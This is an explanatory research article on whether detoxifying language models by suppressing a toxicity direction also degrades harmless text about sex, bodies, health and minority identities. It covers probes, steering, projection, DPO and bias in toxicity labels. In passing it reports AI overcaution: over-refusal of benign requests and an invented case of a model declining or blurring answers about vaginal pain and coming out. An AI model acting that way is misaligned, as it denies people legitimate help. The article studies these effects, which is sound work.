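# Does suppressing toxicity in language models also suppress talk of sex, health, bodies and minority identities?

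## What a toxicity direction is and how training suppresses it

Language models learn to write from very large collections of text, much of it from the web, and some of that text is abusive. Without further treatment, the models sometimes produce insults, slurs and threats. Detoxification means any change to a model, its training data or the way it picks its words that is meant to make such output rarer. In one family of methods, researchers look for a pattern in the model's internal numbers that goes with abusive language, then push the model away from that pattern.

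Suppose a company has suppressed toxicity in a model this way, and the model no longer insults anyone. A woman asks it about a sharp pain in her vagina and gets two vague sentences about looking after herself. A teenager asks how to tell his parents that he is gay, and the model declines to discuss it. Neither question is hostile, but both contain words that often appear near hostility online. A method that fails to separate the words from the hostility could produce these responses.

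The case is invented, but people do ask chatbots questions like these. Users of the menstrual-health chatbot in *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) asked about severe pain "in the urinary area" and whether white discharge after a period is normal. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), ten of the 18 participants had made health decisions based on what a chatbot told them about sexual and reproductive health.

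### What counts as toxic

In this research, toxicity means language that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and therefore likely to make someone leave a discussion. The definition comes from Perspective API, a free comment-scoring service built by Google's incubator Jigsaw. It doesn't mention sex or bodies, and Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists "sexually explicit" and "identity attack" as separately scored attributes, so a frank question about anatomy should in principle score low for toxicity. Judgements of toxicity are still subjective. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that they depend on the rater's cultural background and the context the rater infers, and give sarcasm and political discontent as cases where raters may differ.

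Jigsaw built Perspective API for comment sections, and AI developers later adopted it. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's engineering manager Lucy Vasserman named Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had used it to evaluate model output and cut harmful training data. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counts 29 research papers that used it to filter training text and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but a good deal of published work already uses its definition of toxicity and its scores.

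### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it holds a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. In GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers in this area often study, the list has 1,024 entries and there are 24 layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the list at a given layer. After the last layer, the model compares the list with a stored list for every token in its vocabulary, and the best matches become the most probable next tokens.

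A list of 1,024 numbers is also a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions. Moving in a given direction in that space means changing the numbers in fixed proportions, for example by raising the first a little, lowering the second and leaving the third unchanged. The idea that a concept can correspond to a direction goes back to word representations in which the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". To measure how far an activation lies along a direction, one scales the direction to length 1, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. This sum is called the dot product.

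*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent every feature as a direction, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The survey's main criticism is that claims about linear representation mean little unless they specify the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset. A toxicity direction is therefore a direction along which toxic and non-toxic text differ in one layer of one model, according to one set of labelled examples. A different set of labels may give a different direction.

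### Two ways to find one

The first way is to train a toxicity probe, a simple linear classifier that takes activations as input and predicts toxicity labels. One runs many labelled comments through the model, averages the activations over each comment's tokens to get $\bar{x}$, and fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$P(\text{toxic}) = \sigma(w \cdot \bar{x} + b)$$

comes out high for comments labelled toxic and low for the rest. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights $w$ form a list as long as the activation, so they are themselves a direction. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, fitted such probes on 561,808 comments from a public Jigsaw dataset.

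The labels used to train a probe can come from a classifier instead of people. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used an existing toxicity classifier to score a model's replies to toxic prompts, and labelled replies scoring 0.5 or above as toxic. A probe trained on such labels learns to reproduce the classifier's judgments, including its mistakes.

Probing predates work on toxicity. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it through studies that tested whether a layer's activations reveal properties such as syntactic category or sentence length, and they warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information. A probe that predicts toxicity well shows that the activations carry information about it, but not that the model uses that information when choosing its next word. Testing that requires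 intervening in the model.

The other way to find the direction, which needs no classifier, is to average the activations of the toxic texts and subtract the average for the non-toxic texts. In a toy model whose activations have only two entries, if toxic texts average (4, 1) and non-toxic texts average (1, 1), the difference is (3, 0). Scaled to length 1, this gives the toxicity direction (1, 0). *ConVAWG* (2026) builds its vector this way from pairs of toxic and clean comments but, in the reverse of detoxification, adds the vector to generate abusive dialogue at a controlled intensity.

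Both calculations pick up whatever separates the toxic texts from the non-toxic ones, whether or not it is hostility. If the toxic texts also mention genitals more often, the direction can include that difference too. The obvious safeguard is to use matched pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts that are alike in everything except toxicity, but good pairs are hard to find.

### Ways to act on it

Steering means adding or subtracting a fixed direction in the activations while the model runs. With a direction $v$ of length 1 and a chosen strength $\alpha$, each activation $x$ becomes

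$$x' = x - \alpha v.$$

Plain steering moves everything by the same amount. In the toy model with $\alpha = 2$, it moves the toxic average from (4, 1) to (2, 1) and the harmless average from (1, 1) to (−1, 1).

Projection instead removes from each activation whatever part of it lies along the direction:

$$x' = x - (x \cdot v)\,v.$$

Now both averages land on (0, 1). The toxic one has lost 4 and the harmless one has lost 1.

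These methods differ in their goals as well as their calculations. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) argues that erasure suits a concept like gender, where one may want the model to stop telling the two cases apart, better than it suits toxicity. A model that can no longer distinguish toxic from non-toxic text might write more toxic text. The paper also justifies using the difference of averages mathematically. Suppose we change only the activations of toxic texts, using a linear map plus a shift, so that their average matches that of the non-toxic texts. The smallest such change, measured by average squared distance, is to add the non-toxic average minus the toxic one.

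That result depends on being able to tell which activations are toxic. In their text-generation experiment, Singh and colleagues steered only activations that were closer to the toxic average than to the non-toxic one. Researchers are still working on when to intervene. *GAPS* (2026), for example, adds gates to steering methods, with the stated aim that generation in benign contexts "should remain untouched".

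One can also build the change into the model permanently by editing its weights, the numbers fixed in training. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, start from matched toxic and non-toxic sentences and take the difference in activations within each pair. They strip out the component along the average non-toxic activation, which mostly reflects common words and punctuation, and find the few directions that account for most of what is left. If $P$ is the matrix that projects onto those directions, each edited weight matrix is

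$$W' = (I - P)\,W,$$

where $I$ is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. They apply this to matrices that write into the residual stream, which afterwards can write nothing along the removed directions, whatever the input. The edit happens once and costs nothing at run time.

All of these methods avoid harming other content only if the directions for different concepts are suitably arranged. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains that the ideal of steering without side effects depends on unrelated concepts lying at right angles to one another.

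### How DPO gets there without naming a direction

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. Each training example has a prompt $w$, a preferred continuation $y_+$, here a harmless one, and a rejected continuation $y_-$, here a toxic one. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_+ \mid w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_- \mid w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid w)}\right),$$

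where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under a frozen copy of the original, and $\beta$ a scaling constant. The quantity falls when the harmless continuation gains probability, relative to the original model, and the toxic one loses it. No direction appears anywhere in the formula. But if toxic continuations have something in common in the activations, one way to make them all less likely is to move the activations away from it. Yang and colleagues describe DPO's effect in four models as a great many small shifts across neurons that add up to a net movement away from the probe's direction, a more spread-out account than the one that Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, had given for GPT-2. There is a wrinkle in both studies, which share a training set: its toxic continuations came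 from a generator that a toxicity probe had guided. The direction was missing from the formula but not from the data.

### Measures that work elsewhere

Developers have other tools against toxicity, and evidence about one tool does not automatically carry over to another.

Developers can filter the training data. Welbl and colleagues trained models on versions of a web corpus from which they had removed every document above a chosen Perspective score, and the strictest threshold kept 22% of the documents. If a model trained this way writes badly about gay life, it is probably because its training data contained little about it, which is a different fault from having learned the subject and avoiding it. Developers can also filter the output. In the same paper, the model writes up to four continuations, a separate classifier scores them, and the reader gets the first with a score below 0.01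 or, if there is none, the lowest-scoring one. This leaves the model unchanged, so it can still write a harmless sentence about gay life, but the reader may never see it.

In refusal training, developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with answers that decline them. A known side effect is over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine programming question. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that the model also learns to associate refusal with the harmless parts of harmful requests, such as "create a video" and "can you help me" in a request for help with a fake testimonial video. This closely resembles the suspected confusion over toxicity. However, refusal training uses dangerous requests and teaches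 the model to decline, while a toxicity direction comes from rude comments and detoxification teaches the model to avoid certain kinds of wording.

The woman in the opening case could have received her vague answer in any of these ways, and her transcript alone would not show which.

### Perplexity and false positives

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so higher is worse. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, and the loss is higher when the model gives the actual next token less probability. The standard model of Welbl and colleagues has a loss of 2.40 on its validation text, so its perplexity is $e^{2.40}$, about 11. The model is roughly as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens.

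Perplexity over a whole test text can barely change even when detoxification makes a model much worse at predicting passages on one topic, so the small changes that researchers often report may not show that it did little harm. In an invented example, one token in a hundred of the test text belongs to passages about sexual health, and detoxification raises the loss on those passages from 2.40 to 3.40 but leaves the loss on the rest unchanged. Perplexity on the sexual-health passages rises from 11 to 30. Over the whole text, the loss rises only to 2.41 and perplexity from 11.0 to 11.1.

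A false positive is harmless text that a classifier flags as toxic or unsafe. For example, "My brother is gay and we threw him a party" would be a false positive if flagged. A classifier that flags 30 out of 1,000 harmless comments has a false positive rate of 3%. That average can hide differences between subjects, since the 30 might be spread evenly over all subjects or nearly all mention gay people.

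### The suspicion as four claims

The worry behind the opening case is a causal chain, and each link needs its own evidence.

1. **Toxicity labels mix hostility with subject matter.** This can happen because raters or classifiers wrongly mark harmless text about sex, bodies or minorities, or harmless text in a dialect such as African American English. It can also happen when every label is right, if hostile comments simply mention these things more often than other comments do.
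2. **The learned direction inherits the mixture.** If so, harmless sentences on these subjects should lie further towards the toxic end than harmless sentences on, say, gardening.
3. **Suppressing the direction damages harmless text.** Testing this takes a comparison of the same model before and after, on text about the subjects in question.
4. **Users of deployed assistants notice.** Here the evidence has to come from the products people use and from what those people report.

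The links can fail separately. Labels might be badly skewed, yet a probe trained on them might detect little except swearing. A direction might encode a good deal about sex, yet a small shift along it might change almost nothing. A research model might be damaged in ways that no commercial assistant is, because commercial developers used other methods or repaired the fault later. The fourth claim could also be true on its own, since people may well get evasive answers about their bodies from an assistant whose developer never suppressed a toxicity direction.

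## Why removing one direction can remove other content

A subject can become part of a toxicity direction just because it is more common in toxic texts. A toy model with two dimensions shows how this happens, and how much a harmless sentence on that subject loses when the direction is removed.

### A toy model

Suppose an activation consists of a hostility part along a direction $t$ and a sex-topic part along a direction $b$. Both directions have length 1 and they are at right angles, so the model represents hostility and sex with no overlap. The hostility part is 1 if the text is hostile, the topic part is 1 if the text is about sex, and each is 0 otherwise.

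Now suppose that 40% of the toxic training texts and 5% of the non-toxic ones are about sex. The toxic average is $t + 0.40b$, the non-toxic average is $0.05b$, and the difference of means is

$$d = t + 0.35\,b.$$

The overlap of 0.35 is the difference between the two percentages. Averaging added the topic to the direction, even though the examples are labelled correctly and the model distinguishes the topic from toxicity.

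Take a harmless sentence about sexual health, $x = b$. Its dot product with $d$ is 0.35, compared with 1 for an insult that has nothing to do with sex and 0 for a harmless sentence about gardening. To project out $d$, whose squared length is 1.1225, we compute

$$x' = b - \frac{0.35}{1.1225}\,(t + 0.35\,b) \approx 0.89\,b - 0.31\,t.$$

The sentence has lost 11% of its topic part and gained a hostility part of −0.31, which no training text had. Projection guarantees only that nothing is left along $d$. The remaining topic part contributes 0.31 along $d$, so a negative hostility part has to cancel it. It's hard to guess what a real model would write from such a point.

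Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, produced this kind of contamination on purpose. For each of ten concepts, they built a steering vector by subtracting the average activation over all concepts from the average for that concept. They did this once with a natural mix of topics and once with the same number of texts, about 90% of them from a single topic. With the skewed texts, the cosine similarity between the vector and the topic's direction reached 0.849. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions scaled to length 1. For $d$ and $b$ in the toy model it is 0.33.) A combined score for concept, fluency and instruction-following fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and deleting the topic's direction from the vector raised it to 0.583. Unbalanced training texts were therefore enough to shift the vector toward that topic in a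 real model. However, the researchers were adding concepts to the model's output, not suppressing toxicity, and they didn't measure what happened to harmless text on the topic.

Other ways of calculating a direction have the same weakness. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), the models almost always got one kind of logic question right when the answer was "contradiction" and almost always got it wrong otherwise. A vector built from their successes and failures could therefore simply push them towards that answer. A vector from principal component analysis, which finds the main axis of variation, failed in the same way.

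### Projection and subtraction

If we steer instead, by subtracting $d$ once from the sexual-health sentence, we get

$$b - d = 0.65\,b - t.$$

Suppose the direction $d$ has a hostility part of 1 and a topic part of $m$, and a non-hostile text on that topic has a hostility part of 0 and a topic part of 1. Projecting out $d$ removes a share $m^2/(1+m^2)$ of the text's topic part, while subtracting $d$ once removes a share $m$. With $m = 0.35$, subtraction removes 35% of the topic part and leaves the text with a hostility part of −1.

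| Overlap | Topic part lost to projection | Hostility part after projection | Topic part lost to subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% | −0.10 | 10% |
| 0.35 | 11% | −0.31 | 35% |
| 0.80 | 39% | −0.49 | 80% |

When the overlap is small, the loss under projection grows roughly with its square, because the overlap determines both how much of $d$ the sentence contains and how much of what we remove is topic. Subtraction removes the same amount of $d$ from every text, so its loss grows in proportion to the overlap. It even changes the gardening sentence, which projection does not change, leaving it with a topic part of −0.35 and a hostility part of −1.

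The effect of subtraction also depends on its strength. Subtracting $d$ twice leaves the sexual-health sentence with only 0.30 of its topic part, whereas projecting out the same direction twice does no more than doing it once. Subtraction is gentler in one respect, because it shifts all texts by the same amount and so keeps the sexual-health and gardening sentences the same distance apart. The information is still there, but later layers receive values they were not trained on.

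Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, steered a Llama chat model with seven billion parameters towards seven behaviours, such as refusal, using multiple-choice questions. To test what steering does to inputs that need no correction, they looked separately at the questions where the model already preferred the desired answer. On these questions, adding the difference of means lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by between 7 and 53 percentage points. Across all questions, it was still the best of the four vectors they compared. They point out that the calculation finds the best shift from bad examples to good ones but ignores the effect on examples that are already good. A vector from a trained classifier raised the probability for all seven behaviours, by 1 to 12 points. This may be partly because it pushed less hard,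 since it was much shorter in the case they plotted. The study did not cover toxicity or sex, but it shows that a shift can help on average while harming inputs that were already fine.

The natural fix is to steer only the texts that look toxic, as Singh and colleagues did with their nearest-average rule. If we add normally distributed noise with a variance of 0.05 on each axis of the toy model, a rule like this wrongly steers about 17% of harmless sentences about sexual health and 0.7% of harmless sentences about gardening. It prevents most of the damage, but the remaining damage falls mainly on the topic over-represented in the toxic texts.

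### When a trained probe leans on the topic less

The difference of means depends only on the two averages. A logistic-regression probe, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, fits its weights to all the training activations, so it can also respond to how widely texts with the same label vary. The easiest version to work out by hand is the linear discriminant,

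$$w = \Sigma^{-1} d,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes. In the toy model this just means dividing each part of $d$ by the variance along its own axis.

Texts with the same label differ only by noise along the hostility axis, so the variance there is 0.05. The variance along the topic axis is larger because each class contains both texts that are about sex and texts that are not. This adds $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$ for the toxic class and $0.05 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$ for the non-toxic class, or 0.144 on average with classes of equal size. With the noise, the total is 0.194. The hostility weight is therefore $1/0.05 = 20$ and the topic weight is $0.35/0.194 \approx 1.8$, about 0.09 of the hostility weight. The topic weight is small because hostility alone nearly determines the label here. Projecting out this direction therefore removes less than 1% of the topic part of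 the sexual-health sentence.

This protection fails when hostility is hard to detect, for example because insults are sarcastic or coded, or because the model is too small to pick them up. If the noise variance on the hostility axis rises to 0.5, the hostility weight drops to 2 while the topic weight stays at 1.8. Projection then removes 45% of the topic part, far more than with the plain difference of means. The two methods remove the same share of the topic part when the variance along the hostility axis is 0.194, the same as along the topic axis.

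A probe can use a correlated feature even when the concept's own features predict every label perfectly, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. Their proof covers probes that maximize the margin, the gap between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches such a probe if it is trained long enough on classes that a straight boundary can separate. Using the correlated feature widens the margin if that feature helps with the examples nearest the boundary. A toxicity probe could therefore use sexual content, even if hostility alone predicted every label, if the mildest insults in the training data tended to be sexual. In the paper's example, a classifier predicts profession without using gender. Projecting out a gender probe that relies slightly on the profession feature reverses that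 feature for some people, which makes the fair classifier unfair.

Developers also have a reason to prefer the difference of means, because it often changes a model's behaviour more. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tried to make models treat false statements as true. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, where the model accepts false statements as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, with directions learned from statements about cities, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression scored 0.13. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions between a discriminant and the difference of means in three newer models. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60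 combinations of model, layer and concept. They held side effects constant, but measured them on neutral Wikipedia sentences, where damage to one sensitive topic would hardly show.

Marks and Tegmark explain the weakness of logistic regression with a second feature that is equally common in both classes but not at right angles to truth. The difference of means then gives exactly the right direction, while the logistic regression probe tilts away from it, which avoids interference from the second feature. In the toy model, the directions are at right angles but the frequencies are unequal, so the difference of means gives the wrong direction. Real data can have both problems, and neither method protects against both.

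The discriminant is also hard to estimate. Activations have thousands of entries, and $\Sigma$ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than entries. Sadeghi and Becker make it invertible by adding a constant to the variance on every axis, which moves the discriminant back towards the difference of means. If the constant equals the average variance, the topic weight in the toy model rises from 0.09 to 0.19 times the hostility weight.

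### What matched pairs cancel

Matched pairs attack the overlap at its source. In a simplified form of the model that Uppaal and colleagues use, the activations for the two texts in pair $i$ are

$$x_i^{+} = \text{toxic part}_i + \text{context part}_i + \text{noise},$$

$$x_i^{-} = \text{context part}_i + \text{noise}.$$

If each toxic text is paired with a harmless text on the same topic, subtracting the harmless text's representation from the toxic text's leaves the toxic part and some noise. Whatever the two texts share cancels, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes. In the toy model, every hostile sentence about sex would get a harmless partner about sex. The topic would then appear in 40% of the texts on both sides, so the overlap would be 0 and $d$ would equal $t$. Projecting out $d$ would leave the sexual-health sentence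 unchanged. Subtracting $d$ would still push the sentence's hostility part to −1, but would no longer reduce its topic part.

Pairing texts helps only when the two texts in each pair are written about the same subject. Pairing the original toy texts at random would give $t + 0.35b$ again, because the average of the differences always equals the difference of the averages. We could also cancel a known topic, such as sex, by adding harmless texts about it until it makes up the same share of both classes, but this would miss topics nobody thought of, which well-written pairs cancel too.

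Pairs that share only a prompt are much weaker. Uppaal and colleagues took theirs from Lee, Bai and colleagues, who started each pair with the same few words and let the two continuations go their own ways. One opening about a television advertisement continues with Donald Trump Jr. on the harmless side and with a crude joke about a prostitute and a fake penis on the toxic side. The context parts no longer cancel:

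$$x_i^{+} - x_i^{-} = \text{toxic part}_i + (\text{context}_i^{+} - \text{context}_i^{-}) + \text{noise}.$$

Leftover context averages out over many pairs only if it varies at random, so sexual content that keeps appearing on the toxic side remains. A method that removes several directions, as Uppaal and colleagues' does, could delete the topic if it varied enough between pairs to get its own direction. Their full model also has a term for common words, which doesn't cancel either. When they left that term in, the edit raised GPT-2's perplexity to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense. When they took it out, perplexity was 32.5.

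Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found a similar failure while looking for a truth direction in Llama 2. In one of their datasets, each item describes an event and offers two possible causes or effects, one more plausible than the other. The two texts in each pair share the whole prompt and differ only in the choice of answer, but the direction that most consistently separated them tracked whether the answer was pleasant or unpleasant. In one item, for example, a host served dinner, and the options were that his guests went hungry or that they were gracious. The second most consistent direction seems to have tracked truth, since it picked out the right answers 70% of the time. Schouten and Bloem suggest checking how many directions stand out, because a clean set of pairs should produce only one.

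### Where the toy model stops

The directions a model uses for different concepts need not be at right angles. Suppose the topic's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.35 with the hostility direction $t$. Even if the training pairs were perfect and gave $d = t$, projecting out $d$ would remove about 12% of the topic component from a harmless sentence on the topic. Better training texts for the probe would not prevent this, because the overlap is in the model.

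Real models are also non-linear, so a loss in the activations may not change the output. For example, a model might name a body part plainly when the topic part is above 0.5 and use a euphemism otherwise. With an overlap of 0.35, the model still uses the plain word after either projection, which leaves 0.89, or subtraction, which leaves 0.65. With an overlap of 0.8, it still uses the plain word after projection, which leaves 0.61, but switches to the euphemism after subtraction, which leaves 0.20. Sometimes even a large shift in the activations does not change the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present in the activations but do not line up with the directions that determine the next token, and steering along them had no effect.

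The angle between two directions in a real model poorly predicts the damage. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as thoroughness, and scored the output on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect. Cosine similarity, which measures the angle, explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best of five alternative measures explained 23%. One reason is that the effect can change sign depending on which behaviour is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No measure of similarity can predict both effects, because it gives the pair the same value whichever behaviour is steered. The toy model is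 a better guide to the effect of steering strength. Within the range that kept the text fluent, side effects grew almost in proportion to strength, as the losses from subtraction do in the toy model.

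## How toxicity labels come to include identity, dialect and sex

In real datasets, as in the toy model, a subject or dialect can be more common in texts labelled toxic than in the rest, for three reasons. The sample may be skewed because researchers collected comments in which people mention a group mostly to attack it. Labellers may misread a dialect, a reclaimed slur or a remark whose context they can't see. Or the labelling scheme may count obscenity or sexual explicitness as toxic, so that labellers who apply it correctly still mark harmless text as toxic. Relabelling can correct labellers' mistakes, but it won't fix a skewed sample whose labels are already right.

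### Groups that people mention mostly to attack

The clearest counts come from Wikipedia, whose editors argue about articles on "talk pages". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained toxicity classifiers on 127,820 talk-page comments with labels from human raters. Early versions gave high scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. If we take the overall share of toxic comments to be 9.6%, as in their test set, we can estimate how many of the comments containing "gay" were toxic:

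$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{gay}) = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58.$$

The same sum for some of their other words gives very different results.

| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Estimated toxic share of comments with the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
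| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The estimates are rough because the published percentages are rounded, and they are least reliable for rare words such as "heterosexual", which appeared in only about 40 comments.

How much this matters depends on how the data are used. The presence of "gay" multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by about 13, so a classifier with little other information will rely heavily on the word. A difference of means depends on the gap between how often the word appears in the two classes, which is small, since 3% of toxic comments contain it and about 0.2% of non-toxic ones do. In the toy model, with an overlap of 0.03, a harmless sentence would lose less than 0.1% of its topic part under projection and 3% under subtraction. A single identity word is probably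 too rare to shift a difference-of-means direction much. A broad subject such as sex, which supplies material for many different insults, could shift it much more.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) found a similar skew in Civil Comments, a set of 1.8 million comments from online forums. For 450,000 of them, raters also recorded which groups the comment mentioned, so the counts include comments with phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a search for identity words would miss. Raters judged 8% of all comments toxic, against 28% of the 10,997 that mentioned gay people and 21% of the 2,499 that mentioned transgender people. The figure was 15% for men and 14% for women. For heterosexual people it was 23%, far above the Wikipedia estimate. Perhaps arguments about sexual orientation become toxic whichever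 orientation they mention, though many of those comments may mention gay people too.

Some of this correlation is real, because people do abuse gay and transgender people online, and a dataset that hid this would be a poor guide to abuse. If the only information about a talk-page comment were that it contained "gay", a higher estimate of toxicity would be justified. But a classifier also has the rest of the sentence. Dixon and colleagues think their models failed to use it because the training data contained too few harmless uses of the word, so nothing penalized the models for treating the word itself as toxic. In Civil Comments, more than 70% of the comments that mention gay people are not toxic.

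The way tweets are collected can also over-represent AAE in Twitter datasets. Abuse is rare on Twitter, so researchers search for it using lists of slurs and other suspect words. The team behind one large dataset estimated that abuse makes up between 0.1% and 3% of tweets, depending on the category. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) examined five datasets that all relied at least partly on keywords. One of them, which Davidson helped build in 2017, started from a crowdsourced lexicon of hate terms. The three researchers say AAE is over-represented in it because some of the lexicon's words are associated with AAE speakers and appear on Twitter more often than the others. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) found that two topics were particularly common in the abusive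 tweets of the largest of the five datasets, and that one of these topics was strongly associated with AAE.

### Adding harmless examples

To address the shortage of harmless examples, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages that contained the affected words, taken from Wikipedia articles. This was enough to bring each word's toxic share into line with that of the whole dataset. By the rounded figures above, "gay" alone needed about 3,200 of the passages. The researchers assumed the passages were harmless instead of paying raters to label them all, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were harmless. They also balanced the examples by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and their models were sensitive to length.

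They tested the result on 77,000 sentences made from templates such as "I hate all ___" and "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", with identity words in the gaps. For each word, they measured how far its false positive rate was from the overall rate, then added up the differences. The total fell by 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages instead raised it slightly, to 77.72, so the improvement depended on which examples were added. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. Most of the disparity remained, perhaps partly because encyclopedia articles contain few sentences like "I am a gay man".

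Jigsaw later used the method in Perspective API. Borkan and colleagues compared the service's first toxicity model with its sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with extra harmless examples. On template sentences, the chance that a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" scored below a toxic sentence without the word rose from 43% to 91%. On real comments of under 100 characters, the model improved for most groups, but not for black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no examples. The improvement was much smaller across comments of all lengths, probably because Jigsaw had concentrated the new examples among short comments, where the imbalance was largest.

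Balancing therefore seems to work for roughly the terms it is applied to. Dixon and colleagues' hand-made list of 51 identity terms covers sexuality, gender, race, religion, nationality, age and disability, but not body parts or sexual acts.

### Dialect and the people who label it

Davidson and colleagues trained the same simple word-counting classifier on each of the five Twitter datasets to find out what it would learn from the labels. They then ran the classifiers on tweets by two groups of users, whose language was typical of either black or white neighbourhoods in the United States. The classifier trained on the 2017 dataset marked 17.3% of the black-aligned tweets as offensive, against 6.5% of the white-aligned ones, and 4.9% against 1.9% as hate speech. All five classifiers showed a gap in this direction on at least one label. Even a classifier trained on expert labels, from feminist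 and anti-racist activists, marked 2.3% of the black-aligned tweets as sexist, against 1.2% of the white-aligned ones.

Abusive tweets may be more common in one group than in the other, as the paper acknowledges, so these gaps don't prove that labellers misjudged anything. A second experiment was designed to allow for this by comparing tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets containing "bitch", the classifier trained on the largest dataset labelled 7.4% of the black-aligned tweets as hate speech, against 2.7% of the white-aligned ones. This is the largest ratio in the paper, but the classifier labelled nearly all the other tweets in both groups as abusive, so a plain toxic-or-not label would have shown almost no gap.

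The frequency of a few offensive words can't fully explain the first result either. The two words in the second experiment, "bitch" and a common spelling of the n-word, appear in at most 4% of the black-aligned tweets. The 2017 classifier marked 22% of those tweets as offensive or hateful, compared with 8% of the white-aligned ones, a gap of 14 percentage points. The rest of the gap must come from other swear words or harmless features of the dialect. Davidson and colleagues did not work out which features their classifiers relied on.

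Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, measured how labels correlated with dialect, using a program that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in AAE. This estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the 2017 dataset and 0.35 with "abusive" in the largest dataset. A classifier trained on the 2017 data exaggerated this pattern. Among tweets that labellers had not marked as offensive, it marked 46% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9% of the white-aligned ones. It had few harmless examples of any dialect to learn from, since labellers had found only 17% of the 24,783 tweets neither offensive nor hateful.

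Correlations like these could still come from the keyword searches. To isolate the effect of annotation, the same team asked crowd workers whether each of 1,351 tweets from the two datasets offended them and whether it could offend anyone. One group of workers saw only the text. A second group also saw the tweet's likely dialect, with instructions to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The researchers asked a third group to consider the author's likely race directly. Each tweet received five ratings from each group.

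Workers who saw only the text said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings. This fell to 33.1% in the group that also saw the dialect and 30.1% in the group that considered race. With "no" scored as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1, the average fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both groups. The average for whether the tweet offended the workers themselves fell from 0.33 to 0.25 in the race group, but the drop in the dialect group was not significant.

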